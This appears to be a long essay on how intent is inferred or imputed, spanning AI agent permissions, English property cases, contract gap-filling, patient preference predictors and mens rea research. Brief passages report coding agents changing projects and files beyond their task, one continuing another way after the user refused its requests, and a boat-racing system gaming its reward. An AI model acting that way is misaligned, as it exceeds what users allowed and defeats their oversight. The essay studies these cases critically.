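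A user's feedback doesn't settle what she wanted, because people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Bhatia and Neuman say that such feedback measures what users will tolerate. They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It uses cryptography to tie a purchase to the amount, merchant and time that a user approved. The standard also carries the user's open-ended instructions. It doesn't claim to enforce them, but its name may lead people to think that it has verified them too. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, give an openly uncertain estimate of whether it matches the user's intent. That estimate should have to be higher for actions that are harder to reverse.

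The estimate is also much less useful when it passes between companies. If one company's assistant reports 85 percent confidence in what the user wants, another company's assistant can't check that figure without the conversation it was based on, and sharing the conversation may expose the user's private affairs.

Bhatia and Neuman offer arguments rather than experimental evidence, and they overstate the difficulty in simple cases. A user who ends up with a ticket to the wrong Manchester can say so, and we have little reason to doubt her. For harder cases, § 2.02 suggests a test that doesn't require knowing what the user was thinking. Reviewers could look at what the AI agent knew when it acted and judge whether it interpreted her wishes reasonably, without being told what happened next. They would sometimes disagree, as jurors do, but designers could calibrate the agent better against their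 judgments than against whether the user complained.

An agent also has duties when a request fails a security check. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user's assistant pays a deposit on an apartment, and the letting agency's software then requires her full bank history and biometric ID. A security program correctly stops the process, and she loses the deposit. A human agent would have called her first, because she might have preferred to negotiate, or even to hand over the documents. Bhatia and Neuman think the system should have asked her before it stopped.

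### What "allow" and "deny" mean

Many AI agents ask for permission as they work, which resembles the duty to clarify. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Because these are self-reports from volunteers, the true level of attention may be lower.

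Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of an agent's 100 requests fit the task and 10 go too far. A tired user reads half of each kind, judges those correctly and approves the rest unread. She approves 95 requests, close to the 93 percent approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because she approved half of the excessive requests, a system that learns from her clicks may infer that she is undecided about actions she would always refuse if she read the requests. In law, her clicks on unread requests would be poor evidence of ratification, which requires knowledge.

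Asking people to write rules in advance isn't an obvious improvement. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants' own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than approving each action individually. Even so, people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that occurred.

Permitting an agent to use something is also different from wanting it to do so. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and altered the README, the file that introduces a project. Neither agent had necessarily broken a technical limit. Under § 2.02, however, an agent's authority depends on its task as well as its access, so a house sitter with keys to every room has no authority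 to redecorate them.

Agents must interpret refusals too. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that "no" might mean "don't read my passwords file" or "don't try anything that needs my password", and they want tools that let users say which. "Buy no more horses" is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent has to decide whether it also rules out borrowing one. If a user gives no reason for refusing, a loyal agent should assume that the refusal covers other ways of getting the same thing, and ask before trying one.

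## What do courts do when there is no actual intention to find?

When there is no actual intention to find, courts supply an answer and often describe it as what the people involved intended. A human agent who is unsure can usually ask his principal what she wants now. But a judge may face a couple who bought a house without discussing what would happen if they separated, or a patient in a coma who never said whether she would want a ventilator. AI assistants face the same kind of problem whenever a task raises a question the user has never considered.

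### Inferring an intention and imputing one

*Stack v. Dowden*, a 2007 House of Lords case, concerned an unmarried couple who had lived together for 19 years and owned their house in both names. The judges agreed that Dowden, who had paid much more toward the house than Stack, should have 65 percent of the sale proceeds. Lady Hale described the task as a search for the couple's shared intentions, "actual, inferred or imputed". Lord Neuberger reached the same result by different reasoning and objected to the word "imputed".

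By his definition, a court infers an intention when it concludes from people's actions and statements that they really had it. A court imputes an intention when it decides what they would have intended and assigns that intention to them, although the evidence doesn't show they had it and even if they didn't.

Lord Neuberger thought imputation "difficult, subjective and uncertain". The judge has to construct an intention for two people who never formed one and might never have agreed. It is also unclear whether the judge should imagine what the actual couple would have agreed or what reasonable people would have agreed. The first approach favours the more unreasonable partner, and the second lets the judge's own sense of fairness decide the case, which Lady Hale had said it should not.

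### The house in Badger Hall Avenue

The problem came up again in the UK Supreme Court's *Jones v Kernott* (2011). Patricia Jones and Leonard Kernott bought a house in 1985 for £30,000 and put it in both their names. Jones paid the £6,000 deposit from the sale of her mobile home. Kernott did some of the work on an extension that raised the house's value by about half.

Kernott moved out of the house in October 1993. For the next fourteen and a half years, Jones lived there with their two children and paid all the household expenses, while Kernott contributed nothing to the house and very little to the children's support. They put the house up for sale in 1995, but it didn't sell. They then cashed in a life insurance policy and divided the money, which helped Kernott buy his own house in 1996. Ten years later he claimed his share of the first house, which was worth £245,000 by the trial in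 2008.

Jones conceded that they owned the house equally when he left. The trial judge decided that their intentions had changed since then, and gave her 90 percent. The Court of Appeal gave them half each, because most of its judges saw nothing in the couple's conduct to show that they meant to change their shares. In November 2011 all five Supreme Court judges restored the 90 percent, but they disagreed about whether they were finding an intention the couple actually had or attributing one to them.

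Lord Walker and Lady Hale, with Lord Collins agreeing, thought they could infer the couple's intention. They reasoned that when the sale failed and Kernott bought elsewhere, the couple must have intended to fix his share at its value then, so that each would keep any later gain on their own home. Half the house was worth about £30,000 in late 1993 and £35,000 in late 1995, which is 12 or 14 percent of the whole house's value in 2008. They considered this close enough to the trial judge's 10 percent. They accepted that inferring and imputing are different ideas, but said the difference in practice "may not be so great". Judges can't observe intentions and have to ask what people's conduct reasonably conveyed, so they use much the same facts for both. Lord Collins added that people will disagree about whether a given conclusion is inferred or imputed.

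Lord Kerr and Lord Wilson replied that the evidence was too weak to support an inference. Moving out and buying another house doesn't show that Kernott meant to give up any further gain, though he may have. They would have imputed the 90 percent because it was fair. Lord Kerr said that a decision about fairness "has nothing to do with what the parties intended", and warned courts not to strain to infer an intention just because imputing one looks less attractive. Lord Wilson asked how a court could impute an intention except by looking for the result it considered fair.

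Lord Kerr and Lord Wilson describe what happened more accurately than the majority. The trial judge had asked what was "fair and just". According to the WTLR law report *Jones v Kernott* (2012), he relied on the facts that Jones had paid the deposit and 81.5 percent of the mortgage interest and that Kernott had helped little with the children. The majority's calculation used none of this. It also ignored the mortgage, and including it would have reduced Kernott's share. The intention they inferred therefore fits a range of figures, not just 10 percent.

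### Who chose the ten percent?

All five judges arrived at the same figure, but whether a court is finding intent or deciding what is fair affects how the loser can respond. If the court finds that Kernott intended to give up his claim, he can answer with evidence, such as a letter in which he told Jones the opposite. If it decides that 10 percent is fair, he can argue that his work on the extension deserves more. A judge who presents a decision about fairness as a finding about intent leaves Kernott arguing about the wrong thing and makes the figure look like his choice rather than the judge's.

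Dave (2011), in a post titled *Jones v Kernott* on the housing law blog Nearly Legal, calls it "amazing" that judges who had just disagreed over whether they could infer an intention thought the difference would hardly matter. The next morning the blog's editor complained that a BBC correspondent had said the court decided the case on fairness, and begged readers not to repeat the error. The correspondent misreported the majority's reasoning, but arguably explained the result better than the majority did.

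Later judges have also blurred the distinction between inferring an intention and imputing one. English courts may impute the *size* of the shares only after finding, from the couple's words or conduct, that they meant to stop sharing equally. Hayward, in *Common Intention Constructive Trusts and the Role of Imputation*, describes the 2015 appeal *Barnes v Phillips*. The trial judge had found no "actual common intention" to change the shares and went straight to awarding the woman 85 percent. The Court of Appeal said that he had left out a critical step, then held that he must have had it in mind. Hayward remarks that the appeal judges were almost imputing an intention to the trial judge, and suggests "greater honesty" about how courts reach these results.

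Parliament had given English judges no power to redistribute an unmarried couple's property, so they could reach a fair result only by saying that the couple had intended it. An AI company has no such reason to let its assistant invent users' intentions. Suppose four friends ask an assistant to divide the £800 rent for a holiday cottage where one of them slept on the sofa, and they never discussed whether he should pay less. The assistant might charge him £140 and the others £220 each. Telling them that the group wanted this split would be inventing a shared intention. If the assistant explains instead that it gave him a discount because that seemed fair, the friends can discuss the discount and may decide on £200 each.

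Imputed intentions can also go out of date. English courts used to presume that a husband who paid for a house and put it in his wife's name meant it as a gift. In a 1969 case, Lord Diplock objected to applying such presumptions to postwar couples, because earlier judges had based them on "the propertied classes of a different social era". Similarly, a default that a company bases on its first few thousand users may suit later ones badly.

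### Terms that nobody wrote

Courts also fill gaps in business contracts. In 1915 the fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her endorsements in return for half the profits. She then endorsed dresses and fabrics without telling him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court held that Wood had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts to sell her endorsements. Without that promise, she would have given up the right to use anyone else and might have received nothing in return. Wood had also agreed to account to her for the profits every month, which would have been pointless if he were free to do nothing.

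Cardozo was probably inferring what both parties took for granted. Other implied terms have less to do with the particular parties. Lord Collins pointed out in *Kernott* that some implied terms depend on actual intention, some on an intention the court imputes, and some on a rule of law.

A default rule is a term that applies unless the parties choose another. The usual advice is to pick the term that most people would want, because that saves the most effort. Suppose 80 of every 100 pairs of traders want the seller to pay for delivery, and writing a clause about it costs £10. If the law assumes that the seller pays, the other 20 pairs spend £200 on clauses. The opposite default would cost £800. But a default chosen this way doesn't show what any particular pair intended, and a pair in the minority who don't know about it will get a term that neither of them wants.

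In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner challenged the usual advice by arguing that lawmakers should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a term that at least one side would not want, to give that side a reason to raise the subject. One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The mill's owners could not recover their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the delay would stop the mill.

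Suppose that nine out of ten late parcels cost the sender £10 and the tenth costs £1,000. If carriers had to pay for every loss, they would charge everyone for an average loss of £109, and the sender of the urgent parcel would have no reason to identify it. If carriers owe only £10 unless the sender warns them of a larger loss, she has a reason to tell them, and they can take special care of her parcel. Eric Posner later argued that contract law contains no real penalty defaults and that the usual examples have other explanations. His argument concerns why courts adopted these rules, and the rules create the incentive even if he is right.

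These ideas also apply to AI assistants, though Ayres and Gertner were writing about contracts. The company behind an assistant knows much more than the user about what happens to her data. If its terms don't say whether it may share her travel plans with hotels, a default that forbids sharing gives the company a reason to ask her. The European rule against pre-ticked boxes has the same effect. A penalty default aimed at the user is riskier, because an assistant that refused to act until she had specified everything would save her little work. American sales law suggests a compromise. Courts can fill in a missing price with a reasonable one, but they won't enforce a sale of goods for more than the quantity in the written contract. An assistant told to order printer paper could likewise accept the market price but ask how many boxes she wants.

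When a written term remains ambiguous, courts often prefer the reading that is worse for whoever drafted it. Insurance companies lose many disputes this way. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that judges use this rule only after failing to determine what the parties meant, so its result can't show what they agreed to. The rule is a sensible way to read a company's own permission screen. If "access to your files" could mean one folder or the whole disk, the assistant should open only the folder. Applying the rule to a user's request would make little sense, because the assistant would be choosing the reading that is worse for the person it is supposed to help.

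### Is an AI system's objective an incomplete contract?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. People can't foresee every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. Some things that matter are too hard for a court to verify or a machine to learn. People may also leave a gap deliberately, planning to revise the terms later or to let someone else decide. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, for example, the boat circled collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want designers to plan for them.

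In the paper's main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker with the same terms would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that law and custom add an implied term against breaking them. If she breaks the vase, she may lose pay or her job, and she will probably feel bad about it.

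A general rule against disturbing things would not solve the problem. When the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should break the vase if she has to. But she should not break it if those people hold the vase sacred and believe breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose systems that can predict what a given community would condemn and count that against an action. They describe this as a separate project from learning what individuals prefer.

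That separation matters if the vase is an ugly wedding present that its owner has wanted to be rid of for years. The robot should still go around it until she tells it otherwise, because people generally don't break other people's things. But the robot would be mistaken if it recorded that she values the vase.

The comparison with contracts explains why there will always be gaps better than it shows how to fill them. Communities disagree, and someone has to decide which one's customs apply. A human worker also has wages and a reputation to lose, and designers would have to build a substitute for these into a robot.

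Later research developed both halves of the argument. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled a system whose objective includes only some of the things a person values, when all of them draw on limited resources. They proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad, because the system keeps sacrificing whatever the objective omits. Letting the person revise the objective as the system runs can prevent this, much as renegotiation can rescue a contract. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For now, AI companies write many of the defaults themselves, in documents like OpenAI's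 Model Spec.

### Patients who can no longer speak

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

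In many places, S's family would have to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the question of what S would decide if she were in her present condition but able to choose, and the moral claim that her family ought to follow the answer. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which requires choosing what would be best for her overall. The two standards overlap, because her values affect what is good for her. English law uses best interests, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decision-makers to consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values.

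Substituted judgment doesn't fit neatly into Lord Neuberger's distinction between inferring and imputing intention. It asks what the patient would have wanted, which sounds like imputation, but the answer should come from evidence about her. It becomes fully imputation when there is no more evidence to go on and the family relies on what a sensible person would choose.

Missouri's courts insisted on evidence of an actual wish. Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in January 1983 left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. She had once told a housemate that she wouldn't want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. The state's highest court required clear and convincing proof and did not think this conversation was enough.

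In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state may demand clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes, partly because nobody can undo a mistaken decision to let someone die. The state also didn't have to accept the family's view in place of the patient's. Later that year, former coworkers came forward with memories of other conversations, and a Missouri judge found that the evidence now met the standard. Cruzan died in December.

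Under Missouri's rule, courts don't invent a wish for the patient, but the rule still determines her treatment when her wishes can't be proved. While the evidence of Cruzan's wishes fell short, the hospital kept feeding her because the state had chosen that default, though nobody had found that she wanted it.

### How often are relatives right?

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a systematic review of 16 studies. Researchers had asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and had separately asked their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than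 next of kin.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that families did no better when they had talked about the patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew*, from 2025, reports that these conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, talking may make people more confident without making them more accurate. But the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were noticeably more accurate. Across the studies in that review, agreement ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71.

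These percentages can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study of 200 pairs, who considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. They agreed 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5 percent of the surrogates predicted that they would. To allow for agreement by chance, researchers often use the kappa statistic,

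$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Here *p*ₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A stranger who said yes for every patient would have been right 97.5 percent of the time and beaten the relatives.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and states that surrogates do no better than chance, but the 68 percent figure doesn't show that. It would be well above chance if patients' answers were evenly divided, but hardly better than always guessing the most common answer if two-thirds of patients gave it. The article also cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what a patient once said may not match what she would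 say later.

### Predicting patients' choices by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule that considered only the patient's prognosis. Based on surveys of Americans, it predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time, and surrogates, who had known the patient for years, were right 78.4 percent of the time. Both did better than the surrogates' overall 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

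In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys that would link people's treatment choices to characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction based on people like S does not respect S's own reasons. In reply, the 2024 proposal that opens with her case suggested training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and records.

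*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) was the first test of a machine-learning predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was accurate 70.6 percent of the time. That is only slightly above the 68 percent for surrogates in the older review, which covered different people and questions. The 70.6 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation, as the stroke study shows.

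Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the personalized version, but have not finished or formally tested their own prototype. They note that the Swiss model came from two of their critics, Starke and Jox, who had doubted that a language model could make such predictions soon. They also cite a study in which models given interviews with people predicted their attitudes with about 85 percent accuracy, though none of the questions was about whether to keep someone alive. The 85 percent is the share of people's survey answers that the models matched (about 69 percent) divided by the share that people themselves matched when asked again two weeks later (81 percent).

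Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if S wrote about life support and unhelpful if she didn't. If she did, her family should read what she wrote, with the date and context, because training a model on it discards any sign that she was joking or upset. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, but the answer may sound like S, and her family might mistake it for her own view. Marchegiani would instead have software search her messages and show the family the relevant ones word for word.

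The warning about S's voice is persuasive, but the choice between the two cases is too stark. She may have left many small clues, such as a series of refused treatments and a remark about her grandmother's last months, that mean little separately but more together. Connecting them to a decision about tube feeding requires some generalization about people, but relatives and judges generalize too. A search tool also has to choose which messages to show, and an unrepresentative selection can mislead the family as badly as a prediction can.

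*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that medical records often contain less information about what marginalized patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects mistrust of medicine as well as cultural differences. A predictor trained on these orders could mistake a patient's fear of neglect for a wish to receive every possible treatment.

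Nobody can fully check these predictions, whether a relative or a computer makes them. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient can't confirm the answer, and that someone who recovers may no longer think as she did. Researchers can still compare methods by asking people who have capacity about hypothetical situations. Where possible, they can also compare predictions with what patients said shortly before losing capacity or after regaining it. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still well. She could then correct and approve the draft, which would make it her own decision and avoid much of the difficulty of checking a prediction.

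### Recording how a gap was filled

When an AI system fills a gap, for example by renewing a user's home insurance while she is traveling and out of reach, it should record whether it used evidence about her, a default, or a judgment about what would be best.

| Choice | Basis | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Flood cover | Inferred wish | She asked about flooding twice this spring |
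| First £250 of any claim at her expense | Default | Most customers choose this; she has never mentioned it |
| Annual payment | Judgment | The assistant chose this because it costs less over the year |

When she returns, she can see which choices the assistant made for her. If she asked about flooding on behalf of her sister, she can correct that evidence. She can change the £250 without proving anything, because the assistant never recorded it as her preference. One overall confidence score for the policy would hide these differences, since a default can be 90 percent likely to suit her even if the assistant knows nothing specific about her.

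The labels also prevent a default from being counted as evidence that users prefer it. Suppose 60 of 100 users state a preference, 36 for option A and 24 for option B, and the system gives A to the 40 who say nothing. If it stores all 100 results as preferences, its records will show that 76 percent of users prefer A, when only 60 percent of those who stated a preference chose it. A company that uses these records to set the next default will be more confident in A without having learned anything new.

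A hospital could present a prediction about S in the same way. It would first give any relevant statements she had made, with their dates, or state that nobody had found any. It would then give the proportion of similar people who would refuse tube feeding, and describe those people. If her family and doctors still had to decide what was best for her, the hospital should record them as the people who decided.

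## How accurately do people read intent from conduct?

People can usually tell a deliberate harm from a pure accident. They are much less reliable at identifying the states of mind in between, and their answers can depend on how bad the outcome was or on whether they dislike the person they are judging. The legal methods in the earlier sections all rely on people's judgments of intent, and so do AI systems that learn from human ratings.

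Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can check what a real defendant was thinking. Researchers who study how well relatives predict patients' wishes can compare the predictions with what the patients say they want. Researchers who study intent usually invent a character instead. If they include the character's thoughts in the story, they can mark answers right or wrong, but only by comparing them with the thoughts they wrote. If they vary a detail that should make no difference, they can show that people are inconsistent, but not which answer is correct. Malle and Nelson (2003) argue that people need well-defined concepts to judge intent reliably, and that even with them, judging other minds accurately is very difficult.

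### Four guilty states of mind

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that has influenced the law in most American states, ranks blame by state of mind. People cause a result purposely if they aim to, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen. They are reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they carelessly fail to notice the risk.

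*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people can tell four legally defined mental states apart. In the study, 201 American adults each read 30 short stories about a man named John. In one, John throws a small rock over his fence and it bounces off his neighbor's window. The middle sentence of each story described his state of mind, for example that he was aware of a substantial risk of hitting the window but chose to ignore it. With the legal definitions in front of them, participants chose one of the four states or "blameless". Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time.

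*The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports follow-up experiments with 1,613 people. In one, participants sorted the same stories using clearer definitions.

| State of mind in the story | Correct in 2011 | Commonest mistake in 2011 | Correct with clearer definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | Knowing (14%) | 81% |
| Knowing | 50% | Reckless (30%) | 53% |
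| Reckless | 40% | Knowing (42%) | 47% |
| Negligent | 48% | Reckless (31%) | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | Negligent (8%) | 78% |

In 2011, people called the reckless stories "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless". That mistake could matter in a real trial because, in Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried at least 16 years in prison, while a reckless one was only manslaughter.

But the researchers wrote the answer key themselves, and nine criminal law professors who sorted the stories agreed with it only 84 percent of the time. Some of the wording was also close to the boundary between knowledge and recklessness. In the follow-up, 42 percent of participants called John reckless when a story said he realized that harm was "very likely" but acted anyway, compared with 70 percent when it said he realized there was "some risk". It is not unreasonable to read "very likely" as close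 to certain, so the 2011 scores probably exaggerate how confused people were.

Better sorting did not change how people punished John. On a scale from 0 to 9, they gave him an average of 4.9 for harm he caused knowingly and 4.8 for harm he caused recklessly. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people can learn to see the distinction but don't think it makes much moral difference.

### When people know what their answer will do

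*Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) used stories in which people had to infer from the circumstances what a character named John knew, because real jurors never read a sentence describing the defendant's thoughts. In one story, John's uncle, who spends time with drug dealers, pays him $100 to carry a duffel bag from Mexico into the United States. John's sister doubts that it is a birthday present. The uncle winks and says it's just coffee, but the bag contains cocaine.

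Across nine offenses with hints this strong, 28 percent of people said John knew, 40 percent said he was reckless and 30 percent said he was negligent. The researchers considered recklessness the best fit but accepted all three answers as plausible, so the spread reflects disagreement, not error. When the hints were weaker and negligence was the best fit, 53 percent chose it, and most of the others chose a more blameworthy mental state.

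In later experiments, the story stated outright that John thought there was a good chance the bag contained drugs. In stories of this type, 82 percent of people convicted the defendant when the law did not require any particular state of mind, and 81 percent did when it required knowledge and the instructions defined that word.

Another group gave a verdict under the law that required knowledge and then chose John's state of mind. One-third said that he knew, compared with 18 percent of people who sorted the same stories without hearing about legal consequences. Some of that third may have been justifying the verdict they had already given. Even so, one-third is far less than 81 percent, which suggests that many people convicted John without believing what the law required. The participants did not hear that the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which might have made them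 more careful.

A company that collects ratings can avoid part of this problem by asking raters what a user probably meant before telling them what their answer will trigger. Suppose the question is whether a user who asked how to open a locked car meant to steal it. If the raters know that "yes" will suspend the account, their views about suspension may affect their answer.

### The chairman who didn't care

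Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company and asked them about him. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Other people read the same story, except that the program helps the environment.

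In a later reply to critics, Knobe reports that 82 percent of those who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories he foresaw the effect and was indifferent to it. Because the story already reveals his thoughts, the only question is whether the word "intentionally" applies, and that question has no true answer.

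One explanation is that people want to blame the chairman, and saying he didn't harm the environment intentionally would seem to excuse him. On that view, blame distorts how they use the word "intentionally". Knobe thinks instead that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, so people who let them influence their judgment are using the concept correctly.

Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. He described a man buying a large drink who learns that the price has gone up by a dollar and says he doesn't care. In another version, the man learns that the drink comes in a special cup and says the same. People were much more likely to say that he had paid the extra dollar intentionally than that he had gotten the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people count a cost as intentional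 when someone accepts it to get what they want, and that they see harm to the environment as such a cost.

If either Knobe or Machery is right, the participants did not misread the chairman's mind. But it would be a mistake to take "intentionally" to mean that he wanted the harm. The U.S. Supreme Court's distinction in *Feeney* between acting because of a harm and acting in spite of it avoids this mistake, since the chairman acted in spite of the harm or without regard to it.

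His decision to approve the harmful program would be informative even if he had said nothing about the environment. Suppose the profit is worth 3 units to him and, if he cares about the environment, harming it is worth −4 units and helping it is worth +4. Under the exponential behavior model with β = 1, he approves the harmful program with probability 0.27 if he cares and 0.95 if he doesn't, so his approval favors indifference by about 3.5 to 1. He would almost certainly approve the helpful program either way, so we learn almost nothing from that approval. People are therefore right to learn more from the harmful decision, but it is evidence of indifference, not of a wish to do harm.

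People sometimes call an injury intentional even when the person who caused it thought it was unlikely. Ginther and colleagues' 2014 article describes an experiment by Mueller, Solan and Darley about an employer who sends a worker to do a dangerous electrical repair. Even when the employer thought there was only a 3 percent chance of injury, 35 percent of participants said he had injured the worker intentionally.

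### Do judges do better?

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, tested 32 professional judges in France. Some read about a decision with a somewhat bad side effect, and others read about the same decision with a much worse one. The judges were more inclined to call the worse effect intentional. Legal intent depends on what a person aimed at or foresaw, so a worse result should not by itself change the answer. The pattern is therefore harder to excuse in judges than in laypeople, though the sample was small.

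Later evidence is mixed. Strohmaier and Kneer, in *Are Bad People More Culpable*, ran five experiments with 1,446 people, some of them legal professionals. The severity of the harm had only "limited and inconsistent" effects on their judgments, but the character of the person who caused it mattered consistently. Both laypeople and professionals said that a morally bad company director had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than a good one who caused the same harm.

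Character can be legitimate evidence, since a person who often hurts others may be more likely to have intended the harm this time. But courts restrict such evidence because people tend to give it too much weight, and an experiment of this kind can't show how much weight is right. Knobe's original finding has held up better, though in a 2026 replication the size of the effect varied with participants' gender, migration status and whether they were managers.

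### Judging after the flood

Hindsight affects judgments of what somebody should have foreseen. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people evidence about the risk of a flood. Among those who had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution, 24 percent thought the risk justified it. Among those who learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, 57 percent found the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made almost no difference, and 56 percent of those who received it still found the city negligent.

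The experiment measured judgments of negligence, not intention, and it had no true probability of a flood to compare them with. But both groups had the same evidence about what the city knew, so they should have reached similar answers.

People can reasonably raise their estimate of a risk after a disaster. Suppose the yearly risk of a flood is either 5 or 20 percent, and both seem equally likely. The best estimate before a flood is 12.5 percent. After one flood, the higher figure has a probability of 80 percent, and the best estimate rises to 17 percent. That new estimate is useful for deciding whether to build a wall now, but it is no basis for blaming the city, which had to decide without knowing about the flood. In ten later experiments with 2,043 people, a harmful outcome again raised people's estimates of how likely the harm had been, and led them to see more negligence.

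These results support having reviewers judge an AI agent's action without knowing the outcome, as proposed in the section on agency law. Withholding the outcome should work better than asking them to ignore it.

### Assuming that everyone agrees

Under the objective theory, a judge has to decide how a reasonable person would understand a contract's words. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested whether people know how widely others share their reading. They chose situations that courts had disagreed about, then asked laypeople and judges whether an insurance policy's words covered each one and how many others would give the same answer.

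Both laypeople and judges tended to overestimate how many people agreed with them. Unlike in the studies of intention, the researchers could check these estimates by counting how many participants chose each reading of the policy, though the count did not show which reading was right. A larger replication also found the bias, but its strength varied across situations, and the researchers could not explain why.

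Part of the effect may be sensible. If someone knows only her own reading of the policy, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance that the next person will share it. Suppose 60 percent of people read the policy one way and 40 percent the other. If everyone followed the rule, each side would think that 67 percent agreed with it. The majority would overestimate its share by 7 percentage points and the minority by 27, even though everyone had reasoned sensibly from what they knew.

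A judge usually has better evidence, such as a colleague's ruling the other way. A developer writing instructions for raters can get similar evidence by asking twenty people what the instructions mean before relying on them. If eight of them read "helpful" as "agrees with the user", the developer has found an interpretation that rereading the instructions would not have revealed.

### Handing over the phone

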